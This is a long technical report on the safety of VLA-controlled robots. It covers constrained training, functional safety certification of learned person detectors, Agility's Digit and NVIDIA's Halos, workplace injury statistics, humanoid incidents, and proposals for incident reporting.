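The best argument for training is that it can cover situations for which nobody wrote a rule. SafeVLA kept its costs low in homes it had never seen. Even when the task was impossible, its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Training with simulated people who sometimes step out from behind corners could also teach a policy to slow down at a blind corner before anyone is visible, but none of these studies tried that.

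The argument against relying on it is that constrained training limits an average. A limit of 2.32 allows every run to cost 2.32, but it also allows 99 harmless runs and one that costs 232. For any cost C that can't be negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

so an average of 2.32 guarantees only that no more than 2.3% of runs cost 100 or more. In practice SafeVLA did much better than that. The worst run in its published cost distribution cost 10, compared with 358 for FLaRe. This is an observation about a few hundred test runs, however, and the method doesn't guarantee it. Hu and colleagues make the same objection, that training of this kind treats safety as a soft goal and enforces no boundary while the robot is running.

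Rare accidents are also hard to learn from. Suppose hitting a person adds one point of cost and happens once in 10,000 runs. SafeVLA trained with 32 simulated robots at a time, and only about 0.3% of 32-run batches would include such a collision. The other batches would measure zero cost, so the penalty would shrink. Developers can stage dangerous encounters more often, as Zhang and colleagues did with fragile objects, but the average cost then describes the staged mix of scenes, and the accident rate in a real kitchen could be quite different. Even changing the colours of walls and floors raised SafeVLA's average cost on the hardest task from between 8 and 9 to 15.3.

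A trained policy can't react to a person its cameras don't capture. None of the training results here includes nearly enough runs to prove a very low accident rate. Training is still useful in practice because a policy that already keeps its distance needs less intervention from a filter or protective stop. In the CarryOn tests with simulated hands, combining collision-free training with a filter left far fewer violations than using either alone.

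## How reliable must the detection of people be, and can a learned detector prove it?

Filters and training can make protective stops rarer, but a stop still has to work when someone steps in front of the robot. Functional safety is the engineering of protective systems that must work when needed, or at least fail harmlessly. It has two main standards for machines. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies to every industry and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849 applies to machine controls and grades them by performance level (PL).

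### Failures per hour

Both grades limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it can no longer protect anyone. For example, a relay fails dangerously if its contacts weld together and the motor keeps its power after a stop command. If a cable breaks and the robot stops unnecessarily, the failure wastes time but counts as safe. A PL therefore stands for an average probability of dangerous failure per hour, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial switches. The table combines the PL ranges listed by Certifico, a publisher of machine-safety guides, with the matching SILs.

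| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | At the upper edge, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 | 1.1 years of continuous running |
| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | 38 years |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 years |

An engineer answers three questions to find the performance level (PL) a function needs. Would the injury normally heal, or could it be permanent or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or often? Can they usually avoid the harm? The mildest answers lead to PL a and the worst to PL e.

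Agility's Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds, or 129 kilograms (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*), so a fall onto someone could cause permanent injury. In a warehouse aisle, workers would pass it all day. The function that stops the robot for people needs performance level (PL) d if workers can usually step out of its way, or PL e if they can't because the aisle is narrow or the robot is fast.

### Why the usual proof does not cover a neural network

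A function that stops a robot for people has a sensor, some logic and an output that stops the motors. A dangerous failure of any one of them disables the function, so for a simple chain the failure rates add up:

λ_function = λ_sensor + λ_logic + λ_output

Manufacturers know the rates for their components from life tests and returned parts. Take a part whose mean time to dangerous failure is 100 years, or 876,000 hours. It fails 1.14 times per million hours, which is slightly too often for PL d. Engineers therefore add a second channel that can stop the robot by itself, and self-tests that look for faults in both. If each channel fails at a rate λ and the tests run every T hours, both channels fail between two tests at a rate of about

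λ²T

With daily tests, the chance of both channels failing independently is about 3 in 100 billion per hour, far better than PL e requires. But a few causes, such as overheating, can disable both channels at once. If these cause 2% of failures, they add 0.02 × 1.14, or about 0.023 dangerous failures per million hours. The total is still within PL e, and engineers can calculate it without running the complete machine for a thousand years.

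In 2026 ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, with more exact formulas for one- and two-channel systems, with and without self-tests. The formulas come from Markov models, which list the states a system can be in (both channels working, one failed unnoticed, both failed) and the rates of moving between them. In its draft of the report, ISO notes that these models assume constant rates and leaves users to check that the assumption fits their system.

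A neural network can miss a person even when nothing has malfunctioned. It can label a child under a blanket "cushion" while its computer passes every self-test, its weights are intact and its arithmetic is correct. Component catalogues don't list a rate for this kind of error.

A second channel helps much less than it does with relays. Two copies of the same network, given the same image, make the same mistake. Two different networks may do better, but all 24 detectors in the 2019 comparison missed children more often than adults, so a second design could easily miss the same child. Self-tests don't help much either. Running stored images through the network every minute can confirm that it still finds the people in them, but doesn't show whether it will find the next person to walk in. The miss rate changes with the lighting, the clothes people wear and how much of them a pallet hides.

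The standards recognise systematic failures, which come from a design error and recur whenever the same conditions do. With ordinary software, developers control these failures by writing down exactly what the program must do, reviewing the code and testing each requirement. For a learned detector, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a person, and a reviewer can't find the mistake by reading the model's billions of parameters.

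Strictly, the failure rate behind a PL doesn't count a miss by a sensor that is working as designed. Makers of safety laser scanners deal with detection separately, using standard test pieces such as a dark cylinder about as thick as a leg. No test piece can stand for every person in every posture, so a learned detector needs some other measure. One reasonable demand is that it should leave people unprotected no more often than the hardware does. If n people an hour need the robot to stop for them and the detector misses a fraction p of them, the number left unprotected each hour is

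n × p

With ten such encounters an hour, staying below one per million hours means missing fewer than 1 person in 10 million. The best of the eight street detectors described earlier missed 5.6% of pedestrians. That rate was for single images, and a robot gets many images of each person. If the errors in successive images were independent, the chance of missing someone five times in a row would be 0.056⁵, or about 1 in 1.8 million. But someone crouching behind a pallet is just as hidden in the next image, so the real chance is much higher.

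### TR 5469 and TS 22440

ISO and the IEC have begun to write guidance for this problem. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it offers methods but sets no requirements. It covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety: an AI system can carry out part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls, and developers can use AI to design a safety function.

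The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but its developers can identify the properties it needs and methods for showing it has them. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. A small learned detector with one narrow task probably belongs in Class II. A VLA that takes open-ended instructions looks closer to Class III, which is a good reason to keep it out of the safety function.

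The next document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements. In June 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA, which convenes the work on it, still described it as upcoming. Agility Robotics, which contributes to the work, wants the specification to address two principles. The first is that developers should measure how well a safety-related model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and explain the remaining risk. The second is that they should monitor the model after deployment, in case it performs worse than expected or encounters conditions that nobody anticipated.

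Both principles are sensible, but neither sets a numerical limit. If a developer measured a detector carefully and published that it misses 1 person in 1,000, an assessor would still have to decide whether that is good enough for PL d. Companies that need their robots certified are also helping to write the certification rules. That is normal in standards work, because few others have the expertise, but it is a reason to check whether the final text includes a numerical limit.

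### A separate controller that can stop the robot

Most builders avoid the problem by keeping the learned policy out of the safety function. The policy runs on an ordinary computer and does the task. A separate safety-rated controller reads its own sensors and can stop the robot whatever the policy outputs. This controller checks only a few measurable conditions, such as whether anything has entered the protective field or whether a joint is moving too fast, and doesn't evaluate the policy's plans.

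This arrangement lets a developer retrain the VLA every week without repeating the safety assessment, provided that the VLA cannot change the controller's settings, use up the controller's computing time or block its stop signal.

The sensor is the weak point. A safety-rated laser scanner covers one flat plane, but a humanoid's hands work far above it. A camera with a learned detector covers the whole body, but it puts a learned component back inside the safety function. Suppose the controller and the brakes each fail dangerously 0.1 times per million hours, while the detector leaves someone unprotected 50 times per million hours. The total is 50.2 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the range for PL a, even though the controller and brakes together would qualify for PL d.

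An unrated detector can trigger extra stops alongside a rated sensor without making anyone less safe. The detector has to be reliable enough for a safety function only when a builder uses it to remove or replace other protection.

### Agility's Digit

Agility Robotics has moved its Digit robot from the first of these designs toward the second. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. By March 2025, the company had added an onboard safety controller, which it described as providing safety functions at PL d, and emergency-stop buttons on the robot and on a wireless handset. It had also added a communication protocol that can carry stop signals safely over the robot's internal network, and the controlled stop that lets Digit halt without falling.

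That controller could step in if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. It could not protect someone from an arm that was moving normally, because Digit had no function for detecting people nearby. Agility therefore kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

In November 2025, Digit passed a safety inspection at an e-commerce warehouse, carried out by a private test laboratory that the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises. Inspectors looked for mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers in how people interact with the robot. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset" because of this result. That is an overstatement, since OSHA recognises the laboratory but did not approve the robot, and the same article acknowledges that such evaluations are site-specific.

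Agility's next step was what it calls cooperative safety, in which the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance and without barriers. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about the robot then in development, Agility's representative called this a hard problem and added, "we have solved it". Shelton (2026), Agility's co-founder and chairman, was more careful in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, telling the US Senate in March that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

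Digit 5 followed in September 2026. According to Koetsier's launch report, it has AI that detects people and makes the robot stop, move aside or sit down, as well as an independent safety controller. Claims Journal reports that lights and sounds warn people when the robot is about to move. The detection runs on an onboard NVIDIA IGX Thor computer.

Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that in October Agility added equipment from FORT Robotics, a safety company. The equipment includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide. The pendant is a useful backup, but it protects only people the supervisor is watching.

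The evidence behind these steps varies a great deal.

| Statement about Digit | Source of the evidence | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| The safety controller supports functions at PL d | Agility, March 2025 | Earlier Digit, without detection of people |
| Digit passed a field inspection | OSHA-recognised laboratory, November 2025 | Earlier Digit at one customer's site |
| Digit 5 detects people and responds safely | Agility, September 2026 | Digit 5, with no miss rate given |
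| Digit 5's detection meets functional safety standards | Planned inspection, then third-party certification | Not yet shown |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's June announcement (2026). Agility plans to have Digit's safety software and AI components inspected against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and TR 5469 "before final third-party certification". The September and October reports on Digit 5 mention no certificate for its detection of people.

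There is still time to obtain one before the robot reaches most customers. Koetsier gives mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability. In November 2025 Agility was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*, so the date has slipped by several months. The safety work may explain some of the delay, though Agility hasn't given a reason.

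### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 as a set of hardware, software and inspection services for building safety functions that use AI. Agility is its first customer among humanoid robot makers. The IGX Thor computer contains what NVIDIA calls a safety island, a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, isolated from the larger processors that run neural networks. NVIDIA describes the island as SIL 3 capable, which means a builder can use it in safety functions rated up to SIL 3. That rating does not measure how many people a neural network on the other processors will miss.

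One part of Halos, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, uses cameras mounted around the building. It works in four steps:

1. A perception program detects and tracks people and vehicles in all the camera streams. It turns what it finds into events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A monitor checks the images for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution input, for example after the lights dim. If it finds a problem, the robot's own safety functions come back on until conditions recover.
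3. An integrator combines events from several cameras. It passes on only those above a high confidence threshold and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A decision unit on the safety island follows a fixed set of states and rules. It can stop the robot, change its speed, or temporarily switch off the robot's own protection when the system judges the area to be clear. Engineers call this last action muting.

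NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's sensors often detect the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Cameras watch the loading area and the trailer entrance. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the system detects no workers in the loading area, the decision unit mutes the forklift's protection so it can work at full efficiency. If a worker steps into the area, the system switches the protection back on.

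If a worker walks into the loading area behind a tall stack of pallets and the cameras miss them, the decision unit receives no event and keeps the forklift's protection off. When the forklift reverses out of the trailer with a load on its forks, its own scanner might detect the worker's legs but can't stop it. Normally, the cameras and the scanner would both have to fail before the forklift hit someone, but with the scanner muted, one miss by the cameras is enough, unless the protection comes back on for another reason, such as the forklift leaving the trailer.

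The monitor in the second step might not help, because it checks for conditions that degrade the images, and an image of a half-hidden worker in good light may look normal.

The integrator could make this failure more likely by setting a high confidence threshold for the event "person entered". The threshold prevents false alarms, but a person whom the network detects with low confidence then doesn't switch the forklift's protection back on. Discarding a late event can also leave the protection off. Builders can and should change this logic so that the protection stays off only while the system keeps confirming, with fresh images, that the whole area is empty. Veo's FreeMove similarly treats unknown space as occupied.

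NVIDIA calls the trailer example a safety concept that the testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected. That means assessors have examined a plan, which is well short of certifying an installation with a known miss rate, and NVIDIA publishes no miss rate for it. If one worker an hour entered while the protection was off, and the system missed 1 in 1,000, it would leave a worker unprotected once every 1,000 hours on average, or about every two months at a dock that runs 16 hours a day. That is 1,000 times the upper limit on the failure rate for PL d.

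Some of these people would not be in the forklift's path. Muting also helps because managers whose forklifts stop constantly are tempted to disable the protection altogether. A builder could keep much of that benefit by putting a safety-rated light curtain or a locked gate across every way into the loading area. Muting would then depend on a device with a known failure rate, and the cameras could slow the forklift or warn people. Someone would still have to check that the area was empty before closing it off.

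NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for products built on Halos. The laboratory issues a certificate and a report, which the customer takes to an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions for final certification. NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it is inspecting its customers' use of its own products. But the US accreditation board ANAB has accredited the laboratory, and the head of ANAB's parent organisation, ANSI, says this confirms the laboratory's competence and impartiality. The independent body makes the final decision, so a buyer should look there for evidence that Digit 5 reliably detects people.

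### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility's most-cited evidence is more than 65,000 hours of operation. In Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, the company says these hours demonstrate that Digit can operate safely and reliably in live production. Suppose that none of them included a dangerous failure, which is more than Agility has claimed. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is

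e^(−λT)

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 65,000 hours, that gives 46 per million hours, which is 46 times the upper limit of PL d. The table shows how many clean hours each level would require, and how long 500 robots would take to log them if each worked the 20-hour day that Agility plans for Digit 5.

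| Level | Clean hours needed | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 30,000 | 3 days |
| PL b | 300,000 | 1 month |
| PL c | 1 million | 3 months |
| PL d | 3 million | 10 months |
| PL e | 30 million | 8 years |

A single dangerous failure along the way would raise the requirement for PL d from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

Digit's record is much weaker evidence about detecting people than even this calculation suggests, because earlier models logged those hours behind barriers and none of that time tested Digit 5's detector. The hours may still be good evidence about other things, such as how often the robot falls or the controller faults.

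A PL limits how often a safety function fails dangerously, not how often people are injured. Five hundred robots working 20 hours a day run for 3.65 million hours a year, so a stop function with the highest failure rate PL d allows would fail dangerously three or four times a year across the fleet. Each failure injures someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault. If that happened in 1 failure out of 100, the fleet would injure someone this way about once in 27 years. But a robot with a perfect stop function can still hurt people in ways that stopping doesn't prevent, such as by dropping a crate on them.

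### Counting encounters instead of hours

A detector's reliability should be measured by how many of the people it encounters it finds, because an hour in an empty aisle doesn't test it. Developers can collect these encounters without endangering anyone. Agility could run Digit 5's detector on robots that are still behind barriers, without letting it control anything, and compare its output with an independent record of who came near. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 person in a million, Agility would need about 3 million independent encounters with no misses.

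Developers can also replay recorded encounters. The detector's clean record on the robot doesn't cover a retrained version, so the developer has to test each new version, and replaying 3 million recordings is far quicker than collecting them again. However, the recordings lose their value as a test if the developer also uses them to decide how to improve the detector. They also come from people outside a barrier, who may stand and move differently from people working beside the robot.

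Combining two kinds of sensor could reduce the testing needed if their misses are independent. A camera and a radar that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would then together miss 1 in a million, and showing that each one misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 encounters without a miss. But a worker kneeling motionless behind a steel rack could be invisible to both. To show that the radar catches the people the camera misses, a tester needs about 3,000 people whom the camera missed. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, finding them takes about 3 million encounters. Staging hard cases, with people under blankets or behind racks, would supply them much faster, but only for the situations the tester thinks to stage.

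## What do injury records show?

Injury records mostly involve robots that repeat a fixed program. The data in the three main US studies ends in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before Google DeepMind published RT-2 in 2023. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence about VLAs, but they do show how people get hurt by robots whose movements are much easier to predict.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 robot-related deaths in a federal census of fatal work injuries. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched its accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and checked each match by hand.

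*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers nonfatal injuries, using reports that employers must send to OSHA after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also includes minor injuries because it uses insurance claims, though from only one state.

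| Study | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Most common harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 83% | 17% | Machinery caught or crushed the worker |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 70% | 30% | Fixed: finger amputations, head and torso fractures. Mobile: leg and foot fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 87% | 6% | Open wounds and bruises |

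At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence doesn't protect a worker who goes inside it to free a stuck part. The usual protection is to cut the robot's power and lock the switch so nobody can restart it.

This matters for robots without fences because a waiting robot can look like one that is off. Layne describes a worker who was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. Someone tugging a towel out of a home robot's gripper could make the same mistake while the robot waits for its next action chunk. A protective stop isn't enough here because the robot can resume by itself.

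The first known US death caused by a robot, in 1979, shows how little some machines detect. A robot arm struck a worker at a car plant and kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour.

In 85% of the Ohio injury claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed at most a week of work. But about half of the $8.3 million in costs came from six workers whose injuries left them permanently unable to work. In about a fifth of all claims, the robot had no power when the worker was injured. Another fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts into a robot.

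Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as collaborative, a category that covers applications such as welding and material handling. Many of these claims probably involved an ordinary industrial robot that a worker was loading or tending. The claims start in 2001, when few robots designed to work beside people existed, so the 76% doesn't measure the share of injuries that came from such robots.

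The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. But they lacked reliable counts of employees and could not calculate a rate, so the decline could also reflect changes in how many people worked near robots. The data is especially limited for warehouses. Only four claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined, and very large employers often insure themselves, which keeps them out of the data.

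Even deaths are hard to count. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, also at NIOSH, later found 41 over a longer period. The most likely explanation is that the two counts defined "robot" differently.

### Asia and Europe

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured their operators. Of these, 355 were in manufacturing. That share is high mostly because factories use 89% of the country's industrial robots.

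European research tends to compare whole economies. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* describes a study in which work injuries and deaths fell as the use of robots grew. Guarascio and De Simone, who co-wrote the study, add in *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* that robots can still increase the pressure on workers. Suresh and colleagues cite research on developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after robots arrived and later fell.

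These comparisons measure the net effect of robots on all work injuries. If a robot takes over heavy lifting and prevents ten back injuries, but breaks one worker's arm, the national total still falls. A lower total is a good reason to buy robots, but it isn't evidence that they reliably avoid people.

### Injuries from the pace of work

The same distinction matters in warehouses, where a robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robots at Amazon's warehouses were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data covers more than 140 US sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

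An injury counted as severe if the worker missed work, for example because of a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no time off. Given these two percentages, total injuries rise unless more than about two-thirds were severe to begin with.

The 2023 version of the paper lists its method as a triple difference. In general, this method compares how injuries change at sites with and without robots, then tests whether the gap in those changes differs under a further condition. This removes some distortions from a simple comparison, such as a change in injury reporting at every site.

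Severe injuries fell because machines took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. That rise was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The team also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those at robotic sites often found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast and described the job as far more repetitive.

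Part of the result may have another explanation. If robotic sites are better at finding light work for injured employees, an injury that would have meant a week at home elsewhere counts as non-severe there. Severe injuries would then fall and non-severe ones rise even if the same people got hurt in the same ways.

Other figures seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate 54% higher than at its other sites. But the coalition counts an injury as serious if the worker misses work or moves to lighter duties, so its figure combines much of what Burtch and colleagues count separately. The comparison is also unadjusted, and robotic sites may differ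 from the others in size or in the goods they handle. Amazon says, based on its own analysis, that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022.

None of these figures shows how often a robot struck someone. A worker who strains a shoulder picking from shelves that robots deliver may never come within reach of a moving robot. A better people detector wouldn't help that worker, but a lower picking quota might. Robots running VLAs could strike people and could also cause strain injuries, for example if a humanoid hands someone parcels faster than they can comfortably stack them.

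### Incidents with humanoids

Humanoids are too new to appear in these statistics, so the evidence about them is mostly news reports and videos. Several of the cases below come from an online monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software writes the monitor's summaries, and their claims about causes are weak evidence. The summaries also use the word "attacked", although the only established facts are that the robots moved and hit someone.

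The best documented injury happened on 12 November 2025 at a science museum in Xiangyang, China. A Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to *湖北一5岁女童看表演被机器人踢掉4颗门牙* (羊城晚报, the Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the robot during a training session. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that ran the shows.

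*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) reports that the site had no barrier, warning line or attendant. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's training records and received none. In late August 2026, the operating company said it had reached a settlement and would not disclose the amount, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报, 2026).

Other reports are less complete:

- In Tianjin, a Unitree H1 moved suddenly at a festival visitor who had held out a hand. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) blames a programming or sensor error but gives no evidence for either.
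- A Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it was copying human movements, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).
- At a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising. China Newsweek reports that nothing separated the robot from the crowd.
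- A dancing humanoid hit a child in the face with its arm at a shopping centre in Shaanxi. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to a failure to detect the child. The summary doesn't say whether the robot had any function for detecting people during a dance.
- At a university in Xi'an, a humanoid grabbed a student on stage and staff pulled it away. The student was unhurt, as Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, reports.
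- In Urumqi on 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the abdomen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies it as probably a Unitree G1 and lists the cause as unknown. The boy's mother said he had no serious injury.
- In a Russian electronics shop, a humanoid hit and kicked a customer who had pushed it, and several employees had to restrain it. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) doesn't establish whether the robot was trying to regain its balance, running a routine or following an operator's commands.

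None of these reports establishes that a VLA was in control. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that operators run such shows by remote control and need little experience. In a typical show, a person probably selects a kick or dance, and a learned controller may then move the legs and keep the robot upright. The controller doesn't choose the task and may have no camera input. A database entry that says only "AI robot" doesn't distinguish this arrangement from one in which a VLA chose the movement.

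The cases are still relevant to VLAs. In Xiangyang and Urumqi, the robot may have performed its kick correctly while a child stood in the way, and a barrier would have protected the children whatever software the robot was running.

Some malfunctions hurt nobody. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a suspended Unitree H1 that flailed during a factory test until engineers switched it off. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes what may be a separate event, in which an H1 thrashed during testing and brought down a crane, narrowly missing technicians.

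### The lawsuit against Figure

The most serious allegations about a company that builds VLAs come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that Figure fired him in September for raising safety concerns.

A whistleblower's lawsuit against Figure AI alleges that a robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch (6 millimetre) gash in a steel refrigerator door, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* summarises further allegations that the blow narrowly missed an employee and that, on another occasion, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. It also reports allegations that Figure's robots could not reliably sense people nearby,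 that the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop, and that it removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Gruendel also ran an impact test in July 2025. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that, according to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which people feel pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Twenty times ISO's forehead limit of 130 N would be 2,600 N, but the reports don't give the threshold he used or the force he measured. The figure, if correct, indicates how badly the robot could hurt someone but doesn't measure how likely it is to hit them.

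Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The reports describe neither a court finding on either account nor what controlled the robot when it hit the refrigerator. Figure's robots run Helix, its VLA, but this one could have been running a test program or following a remote operator. If Figure kept the robot's logs, they would show which it was.

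### Why there is no injury rate for VLA robots

An injury rate can't be calculated for robots running VLAs. It is the number of injuries divided by the hours in which they could have happened, and both numbers are missing.

News reports are a poor guide to the number of injuries. The Xiangyang case drew wide attention only in August 2026, nine months after the kick, when the family was disputing compensation. If the parties had settled sooner, it might never have become public. The girl would not have appeared in an American-style workplace injury record either, because she was a visitor. Injuries at public shows, where somebody is usually filming, are also more likely to reach the news than injuries in a warehouse at night.

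Official injury records don't identify what controlled the robot. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, the CDC notes that robot injuries have no standard codes and that injury data seldom explains in detail how an accident happened. The Ohio claims each had a description of one to three sentences. In 55% of claims, reviewers couldn't tell from the description whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. They would have little chance of finding out whether a neural network chose the movement. Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports include the robot's model number. That would help, but it wouldn't identify the software, which can differ between two identical humanoids and can change on the same humanoid from one week to the next.

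Most companies don't publish their robots' operating hours. Agility is an exception, having published 65,000 hours for Digit, all behind barriers. Companies also rarely separate the hours when a policy ran alone from the hours when a person steered.

Without data on hours of use or unreported cases, the rate at which humanoids strike people can only be estimated roughly. In the reports above, humanoids struck four members of the public in 2026. If 10,000 humanoids were in use that year and each ran for between 100 and 2,000 hours, the rate would be between 0.2 and 4 people struck per million hours. If the press learned of only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as 40, which is 200 times the lowest estimate. None of the four cases is known to involve a VLA.

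A rise in reported cases is also hard to interpret. China Newsweek cites a forecast that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan to 10 billion in 2026. If operating hours grew as fast, injuries could increase several times over even if the injury rate per hour fell.

Near misses would provide evidence sooner because they are more common than injuries. If robots had 100 near misses for every injury, a fleet that injured someone once every ten years would average a near miss about every five weeks. But the workplace records count only injuries and deaths. The blow to the refrigerator became public only through a lawsuit, which also accuses Figure of having no formal system for tracking near misses, according to the law firm DDG.

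### What makers of automated cars have to report

Automated cars had a similar problem until 2021, when NHTSA, the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order. The order requires makers and operators to report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This window covers crashes in which the system hands control back just before impact, which would otherwise go unreported. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or the car hits a pedestrian.

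On the form, companies enter the software version, the car's speed, the type of operator, what the car hit and the worst injury. NHTSA publishes the reports, although companies can ask it to keep some answers confidential. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the reports alone. California has separately required companies that test automated cars to report their mileage.

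A comparable duty for robots would need more detail about the controller and the person.

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Whether a learned policy, a fixed program or a remote operator was in control during the previous 30 seconds | Whether the case belongs in the rate for VLAs |
| Software version and the instruction given | Whether an update or a type of task increases the risk |
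| Speed, tool and load | Why the contact was harmful |
| Which safety functions were on, muted or faulty | Whether protection failed or someone had switched it off |
| Sensor data and detector output from the last few seconds | Whether the person was out of view, missed, mislabelled or wrongly located |
| The person's approximate age and role, and the injured body part | Whether limits based on healthy working adults protect others |
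| Total hours near people, for each type of controller | The rate |

Investigators of the Tempe crash could explain why the car braked late because they had this sort of log. Raw camera images would be especially important for an end-to-end VLA that has no label for people. In a home, those images could show a family's private life, so the robot might store them locally and release them only after an incident.

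The duty should apply to operators as well as makers. In Xiangyang, one company built the robot, another ran it and a museum hosted it, so the maker might not have heard about the kick for months.

Deciding which incidents to report is harder for robots than for cars, because robots have to touch things to do their work. One reasonable rule would be to report any injury, any contact above ISO's force limits and any fall within reach of a person. Near misses could include each time a robot was still moving when a person was closer than the protective separation distance.

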